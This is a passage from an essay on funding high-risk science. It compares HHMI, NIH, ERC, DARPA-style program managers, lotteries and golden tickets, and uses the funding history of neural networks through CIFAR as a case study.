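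The best-known comparison of ordinary grants with long, patient support involves the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder whose terms are what many reformers want from the government. The institute pays scientists' salaries and supports their work as a whole rather than a single project. Nintil reports that it renews more than 80% of appointments and gives those it drops two more years of funding, so the median investigator keeps the support for 16 years. Reviewers are fairly lenient at the first renewal and much stricter at the second.

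In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute from 1993 to 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They adjusted the second group statistically to resemble more closely the scientists the institute chooses.

After appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. As one would expect from a riskier program, they also published 35% more flops, which the study defines as papers cited less than the scientist's own least cited paper from before the appointment, after allowing for age.

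The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they look, because scientists who write 39% more papers would be expected to have about that many more flops anyway. Highly cited papers increased much more than total output, so higher output alone can't explain that increase. The investigators' choice of subjects is better evidence of risk-taking. They used more novel keywords than the prize winners, and their keywords changed more after the appointment. Papers in a wider range of journals also cited their work.

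Nintil's main objection is that the investigators were already far ahead. The institute looks for scientists who have had a big success without their mentor's name on the paper. Before any adjustment, the gap looked like this:

| Average per scientist | Investigators' lead before appointment | Lead at end of career |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 1.76 times | 2.05 times |
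| Papers in the top 1% by citations | 2.28 times | 2.65 times |

Most of the final lead was there at the start. Career totals also include earlier papers, which makes any later gain look smaller than it was, so the table doesn't refute the 96% estimate. But the estimate is right only if the adjustment accounted for everything that mattered to the institute's judges. They interviewed candidates and may have seen promise that citation counts didn't reflect. If so, some of the apparent effect of patient money came from the judges' skill at choosing scientists.

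The study also doesn't show which feature of the support mattered. Compared with other NIH scientists, the investigators had longer appointments, didn't need early results, and had a different mix of funding. Azoulay has said it isn't clear how far the model could expand, and at the time of Nintil's post the institute supported only about 250 people. A government that offered the same terms to thousands would have to choose scientists with less remarkable records.

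### The European Research Council

The European Union went further than the NIH by setting up a whole agency, the European Research Council (ERC), in 2007 with the explicit aim of funding high-risk, high-gain research. But the ERC still relies on panels. Its 25 panels average about 15 members and mostly cover one discipline each. A panel member judging Starting Grants, which go to younger scientists, looks at more than 100 proposals per round. Franzoni and Veugelers suspect that reviewers with so much to read fall back on publication records.

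In a 2025 study, Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan tested whether the ERC selects the scientists it was created for. Applicants who had already published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants. This held even among the most cited applicants, so weak citation records don't explain it. The disadvantage was larger for younger scientists, but those at top institutions did not face it. The researchers think panels tolerate novelty from people they already trust.

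Like the Swiss study of panel ratings, this study measures applicants' past work rather than their proposals. It does show that an agency-wide instruction to be bold didn't lead the ERC to favor applicants with a record of bold research.

The researchers also tested whether winning a grant made people's work more novel by comparing changes in winners' papers with changes in unsuccessful applicants' papers over the same period. Winning showed no effect among established scientists. Younger winners' work became more novel relative to that of younger unsuccessful applicants, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants moved to safer subjects, apparently to prepare for another application.

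For example, if 10% of both winners' and losers' papers are highly novel before the competition, and afterwards the winners stay at 10% while the losers drop to 6%, a simple comparison would show a gain of four percentage points from the grant. The grant did protect the winners from the decline, but nobody became more adventurous, and if the losers outnumber the winners, the competition may have made the field more cautious.

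Similarly, a study of French programs for new areas of research found that scientists with a history of novel work were more likely to apply but no more likely to win. Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that conventional proposals are often too strong for bold ones to beat when both compete in one program. The ERC has since changed its stated mission to supporting excellent research in general.

### Letting one panel member decide

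Panel meetings may be part of the problem. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores over ten years. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same score. Since the average success rate was 21.4%, this was a relative reduction of 7 to 9% in a novel proposal's chances.

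Some foundations therefore give each panel member a "golden ticket", the right to fund one proposal whatever the others think. Stephan and Franzoni report that the Villum Foundation, also Danish, spends 15% of the relevant budget this way. About half of the proposals that won through its tickets would have failed on scores alone, as would all of those at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. Golden tickets change who gets money, but it is unknown whether they lead to better projects. Villum also hid applicants' names from reviewers, so it is hard to isolate the effect of its tickets.

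### Program managers

The second design comes from the US defense research agency, DARPA, which the government created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A DARPA program manager typically serves for a few years. The manager starts with a problem rather than a set of proposals, then funds several teams that try to solve it in different ways. Teams that meet their milestones get more money, and the manager can cut the others.

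A program manager would probably not fund our biologist's theory about the bacterium. But the manager might decide that doctors need a test that finds any harmful bacterium in a drop of blood within an hour, and pay five teams to try five methods. If each method had an independent 20% chance of working, the program would have a 67% chance of at least one success. Now suppose all five methods depend on the same unproven chemistry, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each method has an independent 40% chance of working. Each method still has a 20% chance overall, but the program's chance of at least one success falls to 46%. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that funders struggle to tell how closely different lines of research are linked.

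Stopping teams early also saves money. If each of five teams needs $2 million to reach the first milestone and another $8 million to finish, funding all of them to the end costs $50 million. Keeping only the best two after the milestone costs $26 million, though the manager may drop the team that would have succeeded.

Nintil describes a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues that supports this approach. The model suggests that a funder can get the most breakthroughs from a fixed set of projects by starting many of them and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the set isn't fixed, because scientists decide what to propose partly by guessing what the funder will tolerate. Few will propose a ten-year idea to a funder who may cancel it after one year. The Howard Hughes results are consistent with this objection.

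Milestones suit some subjects better than others. Franzoni and Veugelers say that funding in stages works for projects that can start small and run quick tests. They consider such projects the exception in the natural sciences because much of the work needs expensive equipment. Convergent Research also had trouble when it used DARPA's milestones for its focused research organizations (FROs).

Other governments and departments have copied the model. ARPA-E applies it to energy and ARPA-H to health, Germany has an agency called SPRIN-D, and Britain has ARIA. ARIA's first two FROs started only in April 2026, so their results can't provide much evidence before 2029. Before then, evaluators can check whether ARIA's managers have stopped any projects, because managers who never do so aren't using the power that separates them from an ordinary panel.

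DARPA's reputation rests heavily on famous successes such as the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. Like Karnofsky's historical cases, these don't show how often big successes happen or what the failures cost. DARPA's funding decisions are also harder to evaluate fairly than the NIH's. An evaluator can compare the teams that won a DARPA contract with the teams that lost, but a program manager's most important decision is which problem to work on. To judge that, the evaluator would need to know which problems other managers proposed and the agency rejected.

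A public agency that wants its staff to take risks as DARPA's managers do may need to do more than remove review panels. Franzoni and Veugelers note that in the NSF program that preceded RAPID and EAGER, staff routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though the agency had told them to take risks. DARPA's managers may behave differently because of how the agency hires them, or because they are responsible for a program and their names are attached to the result.

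### The NIH under Jay Bhattacharya

Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the NIH in 2025, had already published evidence that the agency was slow to fund new ideas. In a 2020 paper, he and Mikko Packalen found when the newest idea in each biomedical paper had first appeared and checked whether the NIH had funded the work. Among papers from 2010 to 2014, the NIH was most likely to have funded those whose newest idea was seven to ten years old, and less likely to have funded those whose newest idea was older or more recent. Papers from the 1990s didn't show this pattern.

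The paper can't show that reviewers rejected the newest ideas, because it has no data on rejected applications. Scientists with very new ideas may have applied less often or found other money first. Still, the change since the 1990s is what critics of the NIH would expect.

The end of paylines and the proposal to withhold exact review scores, both of which came after Bhattacharya took over, make NIH officials a little more like program managers. But they still choose among proposals that scientists send in, and don't design programs around a problem or run competing teams. Paying for more grants in full at the start is the opposite of staged funding. It is closer to the Howard Hughes model, but it covers one project for four or five years rather than a scientist's whole career.

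Other changes may push scientists toward safer work. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the NIH has put one of its four high-risk awards on hold. They also warn about American scientists whose universities expect them to pay their own salaries out of grants. An unconventional project was already risky for these scientists, and it may be reckless when budgets are shrinking or uncertain. A director who wants bolder research needs them to propose it, but they have little reason to when success rates are the lowest in years.

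In a few years, other researchers could check the results of the reforms by repeating Bhattacharya and Packalen's analysis on papers published after them. If the NIH is funding a larger share of the work on recent ideas, the reforms will at least have moved money in the direction Bhattacharya wanted, though the analysis wouldn't show whether the newer ideas were better.

### What would settle the matter

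To settle the argument, an evaluation would first need good data on rejected applicants. The New Innovator evaluation shows that the NIH can share such data. Evaluators would need the applicants' proposals as well as their publication records, to distinguish bold proposals from cautious ones by bold scientists.

A lottery would give the best comparison. If a funder draws winners at random from the proposals that pass its quality bar, winners and losers differ only by luck, so evaluators don't have to adjust for the judges' insight. New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen unconventional projects this way since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw to decide some postdoctoral awards when applications score near the cutoff. These programs exist to spread money fairly or to help unusual ideas, but they also produce the data needed for this comparison.

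Studies of these programs would have to be far larger to detect rare successes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a program had raised the rate of major discoveries from 5% to 10%, a researcher would need about 435 winners and as many unsuccessful applicants. The New Zealand program funded four projects a year, so it would need more than a century to reach 435 winners. At seven awards a year, the Pioneer Award would need about 62 years. The New Innovator Award, at 35 a year, could reach that number in about 12 years if the NIH chose at random among the strongest applicants.

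Evaluators would also have to wait for the results. Franzoni and Veugelers cite research showing that novel papers are more likely than others to be either highly cited or hardly cited at all, and that the successful ones take longer to become well known. An evaluation three years after a grant would therefore count many of the failures and miss some of the hits. Evaluators should report hits and failures separately, because a program with more of both may be worth more than one with a better average.

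Evaluations should also track rejected applicants. The ERC study found that younger applicants abandoned novel work after a rejection, and a program with a 5% success rate rejects nineteen people for every one it funds. If even a few of those nineteen give up a good idea as a result, an evaluation should count that loss as well as the funded researcher's discoveries.

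## Whether promising neglected research can be recognized in advance

Anyone who backs a proposal against a panel's advice has to believe they can see promise that the panel missed. Most of the evidence on how well people can recognize promise in advance comes from the NIH. Its panels have scored applications for decades, and scientists name their NIH grants in the resulting papers, so researchers can compare reviewers' scores with the research that followed.

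### What NIH scores predict

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha matched the percentile scores of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers and patents that followed. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and university. A score 10 percentile points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The gap was larger for the most influential work, with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

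Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% earned no citations.

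Both results can hold because a real average difference can be nearly useless for comparing two proposals. In the reanalysis, a score one percentile point worse was associated with about 10 fewer citations on average. Scores within the top 20 percentiles had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, which corresponds to about 54 citations, but the citations of grants with similar scores had a standard deviation of about 600. Scores therefore explain a little under 1% of the variation in citations ((54/600)² ≈ 0.008). An agency that makes thousands of awards can still benefit from the small average advantage, but a scientist ranked 12th instead of 9th has little reason to think the panel measured a real difference between the proposals.

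Li and Agha also included grants with scores well outside the top 20 percentiles, and large differences in quality are easier to see. The two studies' results nearly match at the very top. Li and Agha found that scores were most informative there, and Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned clearly more citations than the rest. Grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles were hard to tell apart. Some institutes' cutoffs were around the 10th percentile in the years before 2016, so their narrow winners and near misses both fell in that range.

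Li and Agha inferred from their results that the NIH probably doesn't systematically reject high-potential work, but their data include no rejected applications and so offer only weak support for this. A panel could rank familiar proposals well and still give low scores to those with almost no precedent, which would then rarely appear among the funded grants. Citations are also a poor measure of neglected research, since a neglected field has few researchers to cite its papers.

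Panels were worse at identifying grants that would produce little-cited papers. After Li and Agha controlled for applicants' records, scores had no clear relation to how many of a grant's papers ended up among the least cited fifth. Agency staff might be better at identifying weak proposals. *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (Stafford, 2026) describes a British-led experiment testing whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, using funding rounds due to finish by the end of 2026.

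### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

A hits-based funder relies on its own staff, so their record matters more to it than the record of NIH panels. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. A typical forecast gave a 70% chance that a group would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzes these forecasts. Staff had made 2,850 by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

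He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. About half of the events happened, so someone who always forecast that overall rate would have scored about 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

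Most of that modest gain came from good calibration, meaning that, on the whole, events happened about as often as staff predicted. The staff's resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Prieto's, suspected this was because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

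Accuracy at the extremes matters most for long shots. About 12% of the events that staff rated below 10% happened, compared with an average forecast of 6%. Staff who made the same mistake about the chance of a breakthrough would estimate the grant's expected value at about half its true level. Events rated above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these.

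Prieto cautions that the person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and that staff had not yet scored 487 forecasts that were already due. About half of the forecasts looked no more than two years ahead, and many concerned matters such as hiring or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. The forecasts show that staff were roughly calibrated about ordinary progress, but they provide little evidence about whether staff could pick a hit. Older forecasts don't provide that evidence either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past predictions made ten or more years ahead and found that they were often too vague to judge.

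GiveWell has begun a similar exercise, collecting 660 forecasts that its staff made between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 198 had resolved. GiveWell thought its score was reasonable but that its forecasting needed much work.

### Being true and being worth pursuing

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory as the best account available from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. Reviewers easily confuse the two. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, but could reasonably pursue one that has solved fewer if it is solving them faster. Galileo's physics, for example, at first explained much less than Aristotle's, but it was improving quickly.

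Whether a theory is worth pursuing depends not only on how likely it is to be right, but also on what the next experiment costs and how much people would learn from it. A reviewer who rejects the biologist's proposal because they give her bacterium theory a 5% chance of being right has decided whether to accept the theory, but not whether it is worth pursuing. At 5%, a $50,000 search of stored tissue may be a good use of money and a $10 million drug trial a bad one.

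Laudan's test is unfair to neglected ideas unless it accounts for how many researchers work on them. Two laboratories will solve fewer problems a year than two thousand, however good their theory is. Progress per researcher is a better comparison, though with only two laboratories a single lucky result can change it greatly.

### Signals from people

An ex ante signal of success is something a funder can observe before results exist. It is useful only if it is more common among projects that eventually succeed than among those that fail. Many impressive qualities are about equally common in both groups.

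A researcher's record has some predictive value. Li and Agha compared grants within the same study section and year and found that a score 10 points worse went with about 20% fewer citations, or 15% fewer after they controlled for the applicant's publications. Some of the scores' predictive power therefore came from the applicant's record. But citations show that a scientist is good at work the field already values. They are weaker evidence about someone who is departing from the field's assumptions, and a newcomer has few of them.

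A famous supporter is easy to mistake for evidence that a project is promising. Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* is a blogger's account of giving away $1.5 million after receiving 656 applications. He was astonished that a project advised by George Church, a celebrated Harvard geneticist, needed his money, and then he received more applications from projects Church advised. An evaluator who worked for Church explained that Church had a great many students and was bad at saying no. Support from other funders was just as hard to interpret, since some applicants wanted a token grant only so they could tell richer donors that he was on board.

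Karnofsky's ideal grant depends on the enthusiasm of a few well-informed people. The blogger found that the ratings of five expert evaluators correlated at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. Expertise therefore led to more agreement, but the experts could all have been making the same mistake. They could also miss problems outside their subject. His biology committee recommended a project with sound science, but an investor friend then noticed that the project's earlier backer had apparently stopped paying and that a senior executive had disappeared from its reports.

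The NIH data allow a rough test of individual judgment. About 1% of the grants Li and Agha studied had percentiles worse than 50, so someone had presumably made an exception to fund them. Among these grants, those with worse scores tended to receive more citations, and Li and Agha conclude that program officers were finding a few applications that were better than their scores suggested. The result may not hold if officers make most of the decisions, because an officer who can make only a few exceptions has to choose them carefully. Another study of NIH funding, which measured success by scientists' later engagement in science, found that peer review identified future successes more often than officers' discretion did.

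Disagreement among reviewers is a popular signal of promising research, but very little evidence supports it. Carson and colleagues found that scientists prefer projects with more spread-out review scores, with no additional preference for those that split reviewers into two opposed camps. They did not show that projects that divide reviewers do better. Much disagreement is also noise. When researchers recreated an NIH review, 43 reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of the same 25 applications.

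Reviewers can also disagree because a proposal has faults, as they did with Gallo and Schmaling's risky summaries. Three of the microgrants proposals got both the highest and the lowest possible rating, in one case because one evaluator was excited by what the idea would let people do with viruses while another was worried about bioterrorism. A funder has to find out what the reviewers disagree about. An experiment can help settle whether something will work, but success makes matters worse if the dispute is over whether it should exist.

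### Signals from the work

Knowing the specific obstacle that holds back a neglected idea is a better reason to wait for it than general optimism. Years before 2005, a funder could have identified one obstacle to using messenger RNA as a medicine, which was that the synthetic molecule triggered a harmful immune reaction. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that altering one of the molecule's building blocks largely avoided this reaction, and the Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech use messenger RNA with an altered building block.

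A clear obstacle is a stronger sign of promise if people outside the field are already removing it for their own reasons, as happened with the cost of computing for neural networks. It is a weaker sign if each solution exposes another problem, as has happened for much of the history of fusion power. Examples like neural networks come to mind because they worked, so a funder can't learn from them how many fields with an equally clear obstacle stayed stuck.

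A steady supply of small results fits Laudan's idea of a theory worth pursuing, and staged funding depends on such results. But a bad idea can also produce them. Supporters of cold fusion kept reporting unexplained heat long after 1989 without making it reliable. In a 1953 talk, the chemist Irving Langmuir described what he called pathological science, in which effects stay close to the limit of what anyone can detect. A better sign of promise is that the results are getting larger or easier for outside researchers to reproduce.

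It also helps if critics raise objections that someone can test. Doctors who doubted Barry Marshall could argue that the bacteria were harmless and merely lived in stomachs that were already diseased. Researchers could test that objection by killing the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers stayed away. But a testable objection is not evidence that the idea is right. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, and the observers kept reporting the same measurements. Testability makes a program cheaper to judge, and therefore more worth pursuing, even if its odds of success are unchanged.

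Funders can also ask applicants to say in advance what would count as failure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* describes a pilot in which reviewers judged proposals by forecasting whether they would reach defined milestones. Writing the milestones forced people to spell out details that proposals usually leave vague. The pilot simulated only the individual part of a review, so it can't show whether applicants who accept clear tests do better. These applicants may even be more cautious, because safe projects have the most predictable milestones.

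It helps to get the answer in writing, because scientists who judge their own projects afterwards can nearly always find an insight. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Austrian program for radical ideas and found that about one-fifth of grant winners said their original approach had failed. Vingre's article about the same study, *Funding high-risk research*, put the share that missed their original objectives at about one-quarter. Nearly two-thirds said they had gained valuable insights even where their hypotheses were wrong. Some surely had, but the figure rests on their own judgment.

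### What a signal is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of neglected research programs pay off, and that a strong signal appears in 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Out of 1,000 programs, 20 will succeed and 980 will fail. The signal will appear in 12 of the successes and 196 of the failures, so 12 of the 208 programs that have it, or 5.8%, will succeed.

If there are two such signals and they are independent, both appear in 36% of successes and 4% of failures. That leaves about 7 successes and 39 failures, so the chance of success rises to 15.5%.

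| Signals required | Programs left out of 1,000 | Successes among them | Chance of success | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| One | 208 | 12 | 5.8% | 8 |
| Two | 46 | 7 | 15.5% | 13 |
| Three | 12 | 4 | 35.5% | 16 |

A funder that requires two good signals will still see about 85% of its bets fail, and it will turn away 13 of the 20 programs that would have worked. Whether requiring both signals is worthwhile depends on the budget. If each program costs $1 million, a success has to be worth at least $50 million to justify funding programs at random, but only about $6.4 million to justify funding programs with both signals.

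Independent signals are hard to find. If the enthusiasts are excited only because of the researcher's record, their support adds no evidence and the chance of success stays at 5.8%. The result also depends on the share of neglected programs that succeed, which nobody knows. If that share is only 0.2%, two independent signals raise the chance to just 1.8%.

Real signals of a proposal's promise are probably weak. Fang and colleagues calculated that if the NIH could fund only the better-scored half of the strong grants they studied, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being chosen. One in the less cited half would then have a 42% chance, so a good score is only about 1.4 times as common among the more cited grants. A signal that weak would raise a proposal's chance of success from 2% to 2.7%. Scores may be somewhat better at detecting the rare top papers, but contrarian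 proposals are harder to judge than the ones in these data.

### Choosing by lottery

If reviewers can reject bad proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can set a quality threshold and choose at random among the proposals that meet it. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them either by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. *Research Funding*, which argues for such a lottery, describes the differences in median productivity within this group as trivial.

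Medians, however, don't show how highly cited the rare top grants are. At 10 citations per percentile point, funding the better-scored half of the top 20% instead of a random half would gain about 50 citations per grant, or about a sixth of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's data received. The true gain may be smaller, because scores and citation habits both changed over the decades. A lottery has to make up for losing this gain by saving reviewers' time, treating people more fairly or attracting better ideas.

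The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants by lottery since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to over 1,100 per round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose almost as much, from 13% to 19%. The lottery seems to have changed who applied more than how the academy treated them. It also left many more applicants without a grant. The academy extended the trial to 2028 because it was too early to know what research the grants had produced.

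Austria's 1000 Ideas program, designed for unconventional research, offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Reviewers don't see applicants' names, and an international jury decides which proposals can enter a lottery. Vingre and colleagues found that under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less to who won, and signs of novelty mattered more. A random draw can't favor novel proposals, so the difference presumably comes from who applied, which proposals the jury let in, and the absence of a final ranking. Results varied more than those of ordinary Austrian grants, as expected if the program was taking risks. Winners' work also became more novel relative to that of unsuccessful applicants.

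The program spent €16.3 million, and the evaluation also credits it with €47.5 million in follow-on grants. Some of the scientists the program funded would have won other grants anyway, so this figure overstates its effect. The funder, FWF, has confirmed that it will keep the program separate from its ordinary grants.

New Zealand's research funding lottery created a proper control group, the shortlisted applicants who lost the draw. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared them with the winners. The study followed only 88 people, far too few to detect rare discoveries, for an average of 3.8 years.

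Lotteries help contrarians less than they may appear to, because a proposal must pass a quality check before it enters the draw. If most reviewers think the bacterium theory is nonsense, a proposal to study it will probably fail that check.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket addresses this problem by letting one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. A reviewer with only one ticket has to choose which proposal to support, so using it is also a stronger sign of informed enthusiasm. The Villum Foundation has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment program since 2017. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous proposal, and each reviewer can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one, after a final check of the applicants' CVs.

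Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* reports interviews with 24 of the program's winners. They described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling, and these grants as freer and more enjoyable. The researchers concluded that the program generally succeeds in promoting risky, novel work. However, winners have reason to favor the program, and their comments were as much about anonymous review and flexible money as about the tickets.

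Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, notes that a reviewer who uses a ticket before seeing colleagues' opinions is less swayed by them, but may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Waiting until after the discussion can avoid that waste, but the reviewer may lose the nerve to back a proposal everyone else disliked. He also warns that tickets change so few awards that their effect would be slow to measure. If they changed ten awards a year, a funder would need more than four decades to reach the 435 winners required for a reliable comparison of rare discoveries.

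The NSF has tried them too. NSF official Erwin Gianchandani told Science|Business that program officers could already select a lower-ranked proposal that stood out, and that a ticket would give panel members the same power. According to *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, the NSF ran the pilot privately with the Institute for Progress and might not publish the results. As of October 2025, Feliciani knew of no public report.

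He suggests asking reviewers who use a ticket to explain why they expect the panel to reject the proposal and why it deserves funding anyway. If they also gave a probability of success and a date by which to check it, the funder could score their forecasts, as Open Philanthropy scores its staff's, and learn whose judgment to trust long before it had enough hits to compare their records.

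## What the funding of neural networks shows

A reviewer who used a golden ticket on neural networks in 1975 would have waited 37 years for the result that convinced most of the field. For much of that time, most AI researchers thought the approach had failed. A small group kept working on it with modest grants, and today's leading AI systems build on their work. Whether this history justifies backing ideas that experts dismiss depends on what the funders could have known at the time, what difference their money made, and how many other dismissed ideas failed.

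### The objection of 1969

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used money from the US Office of Naval Research to build the perceptron, a neural network that learned from examples. After 50 attempts it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *Mr. Robot* (Onstad, 2018), a magazine profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quotes a 1958 New York Times prediction that the perceptron would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

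Only one layer of the perceptron's connections could learn, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed how much this limited it. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. No choice of weights or threshold makes a unit switch on only when a card has exactly one of two marks. If the marks have weights a and b and the threshold is t, a blank card gives a total of 0 and must leave the unit off, so t is at least 0. Either mark alone must switch the unit on, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, so a card with both marks also switches the unit on.

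A second layer of adjustable connections solves the problem, but nobody had a good way to train one. Anyone who rejected a neural network proposal in 1970 therefore had a mathematical reason. They could also note that most AI researchers preferred to program computers with explicit rules.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran gives a less flattering account of the consensus in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He argues that evidence alone doesn't end scientific controversies. One side wins by gathering enough allies and resources, and the losers then find it harder each year to make their case sound plausible. He thinks the controversy over neural networks ended this way in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. If he is right, a funder shouldn't treat a twenty-year-old consensus as twenty years of evidence. But losers who were wrong also become isolated, so a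 funder can't use his theory to decide which controversies to reopen.

### Who paid in the lean years

In the late 1970s, much of the American money behind the neural network revival went to people who studied the mind. According to a history published by the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research with unexpected benefits, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, each won an NSF grant. They wanted to know how context helps people recognize letters. The same lines can look like one letter in one word and a different letter in another, and they explained this effect with an early neural network model.

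At about the same time, their senior colleague Don Norman got money from the Sloan Foundation for a group of junior scientists from several fields, including Hinton. Onstad reports that Hinton's doctoral adviser at Edinburgh had told him every week that he was wasting his time.

The Office of Naval Research and a private foundation supported the group in the 1980s. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* describes the NSF and Navy grants as projects to model human cognitive abilities. These grants were less of a gamble than they seem now, because a better theory of reading would have been a good enough result even for a reviewer who did not believe that neural networks would lead to artificial intelligence.

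One funder did seek out research with long odds of success. According to a Chronicle of Higher Education article, which a reader quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015), a stranger named Smith told Hinton that he worked for the System Development Corporation and had been reading Hinton's papers. His employer wanted to fund speculative research, especially projects that would either fail or take a very long time to succeed. Hinton got $350,000. The corporation had grown out of the RAND Corporation and made millions in profit, much of which the System Development Foundation gave away.

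The foundation's approach was very close to the hits-based giving that Karnofsky described thirty years later. But it spent far more on setting up a center at Stanford for the study of language and information, where most researchers worked in a different tradition. Judging how well the foundation picked hits would require assessing all its grants, not just the one to Hinton.

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and the mathematician Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, a way to train several layers of a network at once. The method compares the network's output with the right answer, works backward to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly. This removed the main obstacle to training networks with more than one layer. As Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes, the three weren't the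 first to have the idea, but they made it popular.

DARPA then commissioned a large study of neural networks and started a program on them. A 1989 NSF award, listed on Grantome, paid researchers to study the effects of a "major shift of resources" into the field. The lean decades were therefore two lean periods with a boom in between. The boom faded because the computers of the time could train only small networks on small amounts of data. Hinton told the Golden Goose Award that his group had expected backpropagation to solve everything and was puzzled when it didn't. A funder would have called the field a hit in 1989 and probably a disappointment in 2000.

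### The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research

Hinton left the United States for the University of Toronto in 1987. Onstad reports that he objected to American policy in Central America and disliked the Defense Department's role as the main funder of AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that depends largely on public money, offered him a fellowship with a decent salary and freedom to choose his own work. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that this was part of why he came. In an account by Toronto Global, his colleague Graeme Hirst recalled that most AI researchers then believed neural networks were "going nowhere".

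Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists him as a CIFAR fellow from 1987 to 1998 and again from 2004 to 2014. In between, he spent three years in London as founding director of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, then returned to Toronto. Canada's federal science council, NSERC, also supported him after he moved to Toronto in 1987.

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a CIFAR program of their own. Its aims were to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways (quoted in Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

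A press account published about twelve years later put CIFAR's spending at roughly $10 million over ten years. Hemmadi (2024), in *‘Future leaders’*, gives $2.5 million over five years for the original award. Both figures could be right, since CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists a renewal in 2008, but CIFAR would then have spent three times as much in the second five years as in the first. CIFAR's histories of the program don't give a total. The $2.5 million is the better guide to what the institute risked when the outcome was most uncertain.

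That was $500,000 a year, or about $33,000 for each of the 15 or so people who had pitched the idea, far too little to run a laboratory. The members still relied on university salaries and other grants, and CIFAR paid mainly to bring them together. The group's first summer school, held in Toronto in 2005, had 28 people. Students presented their work in the mornings and tested models together on some afternoons, and rival laboratories sometimes beat each other to a solution.

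Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on which programs to support, was a physician and couldn't judge the technical case. He noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke. He also liked the scale of the problem and the group members' willingness to risk their reputations for it. These are weak evidence, since followers of a mistaken theory also admire their leader and put up with ridicule.

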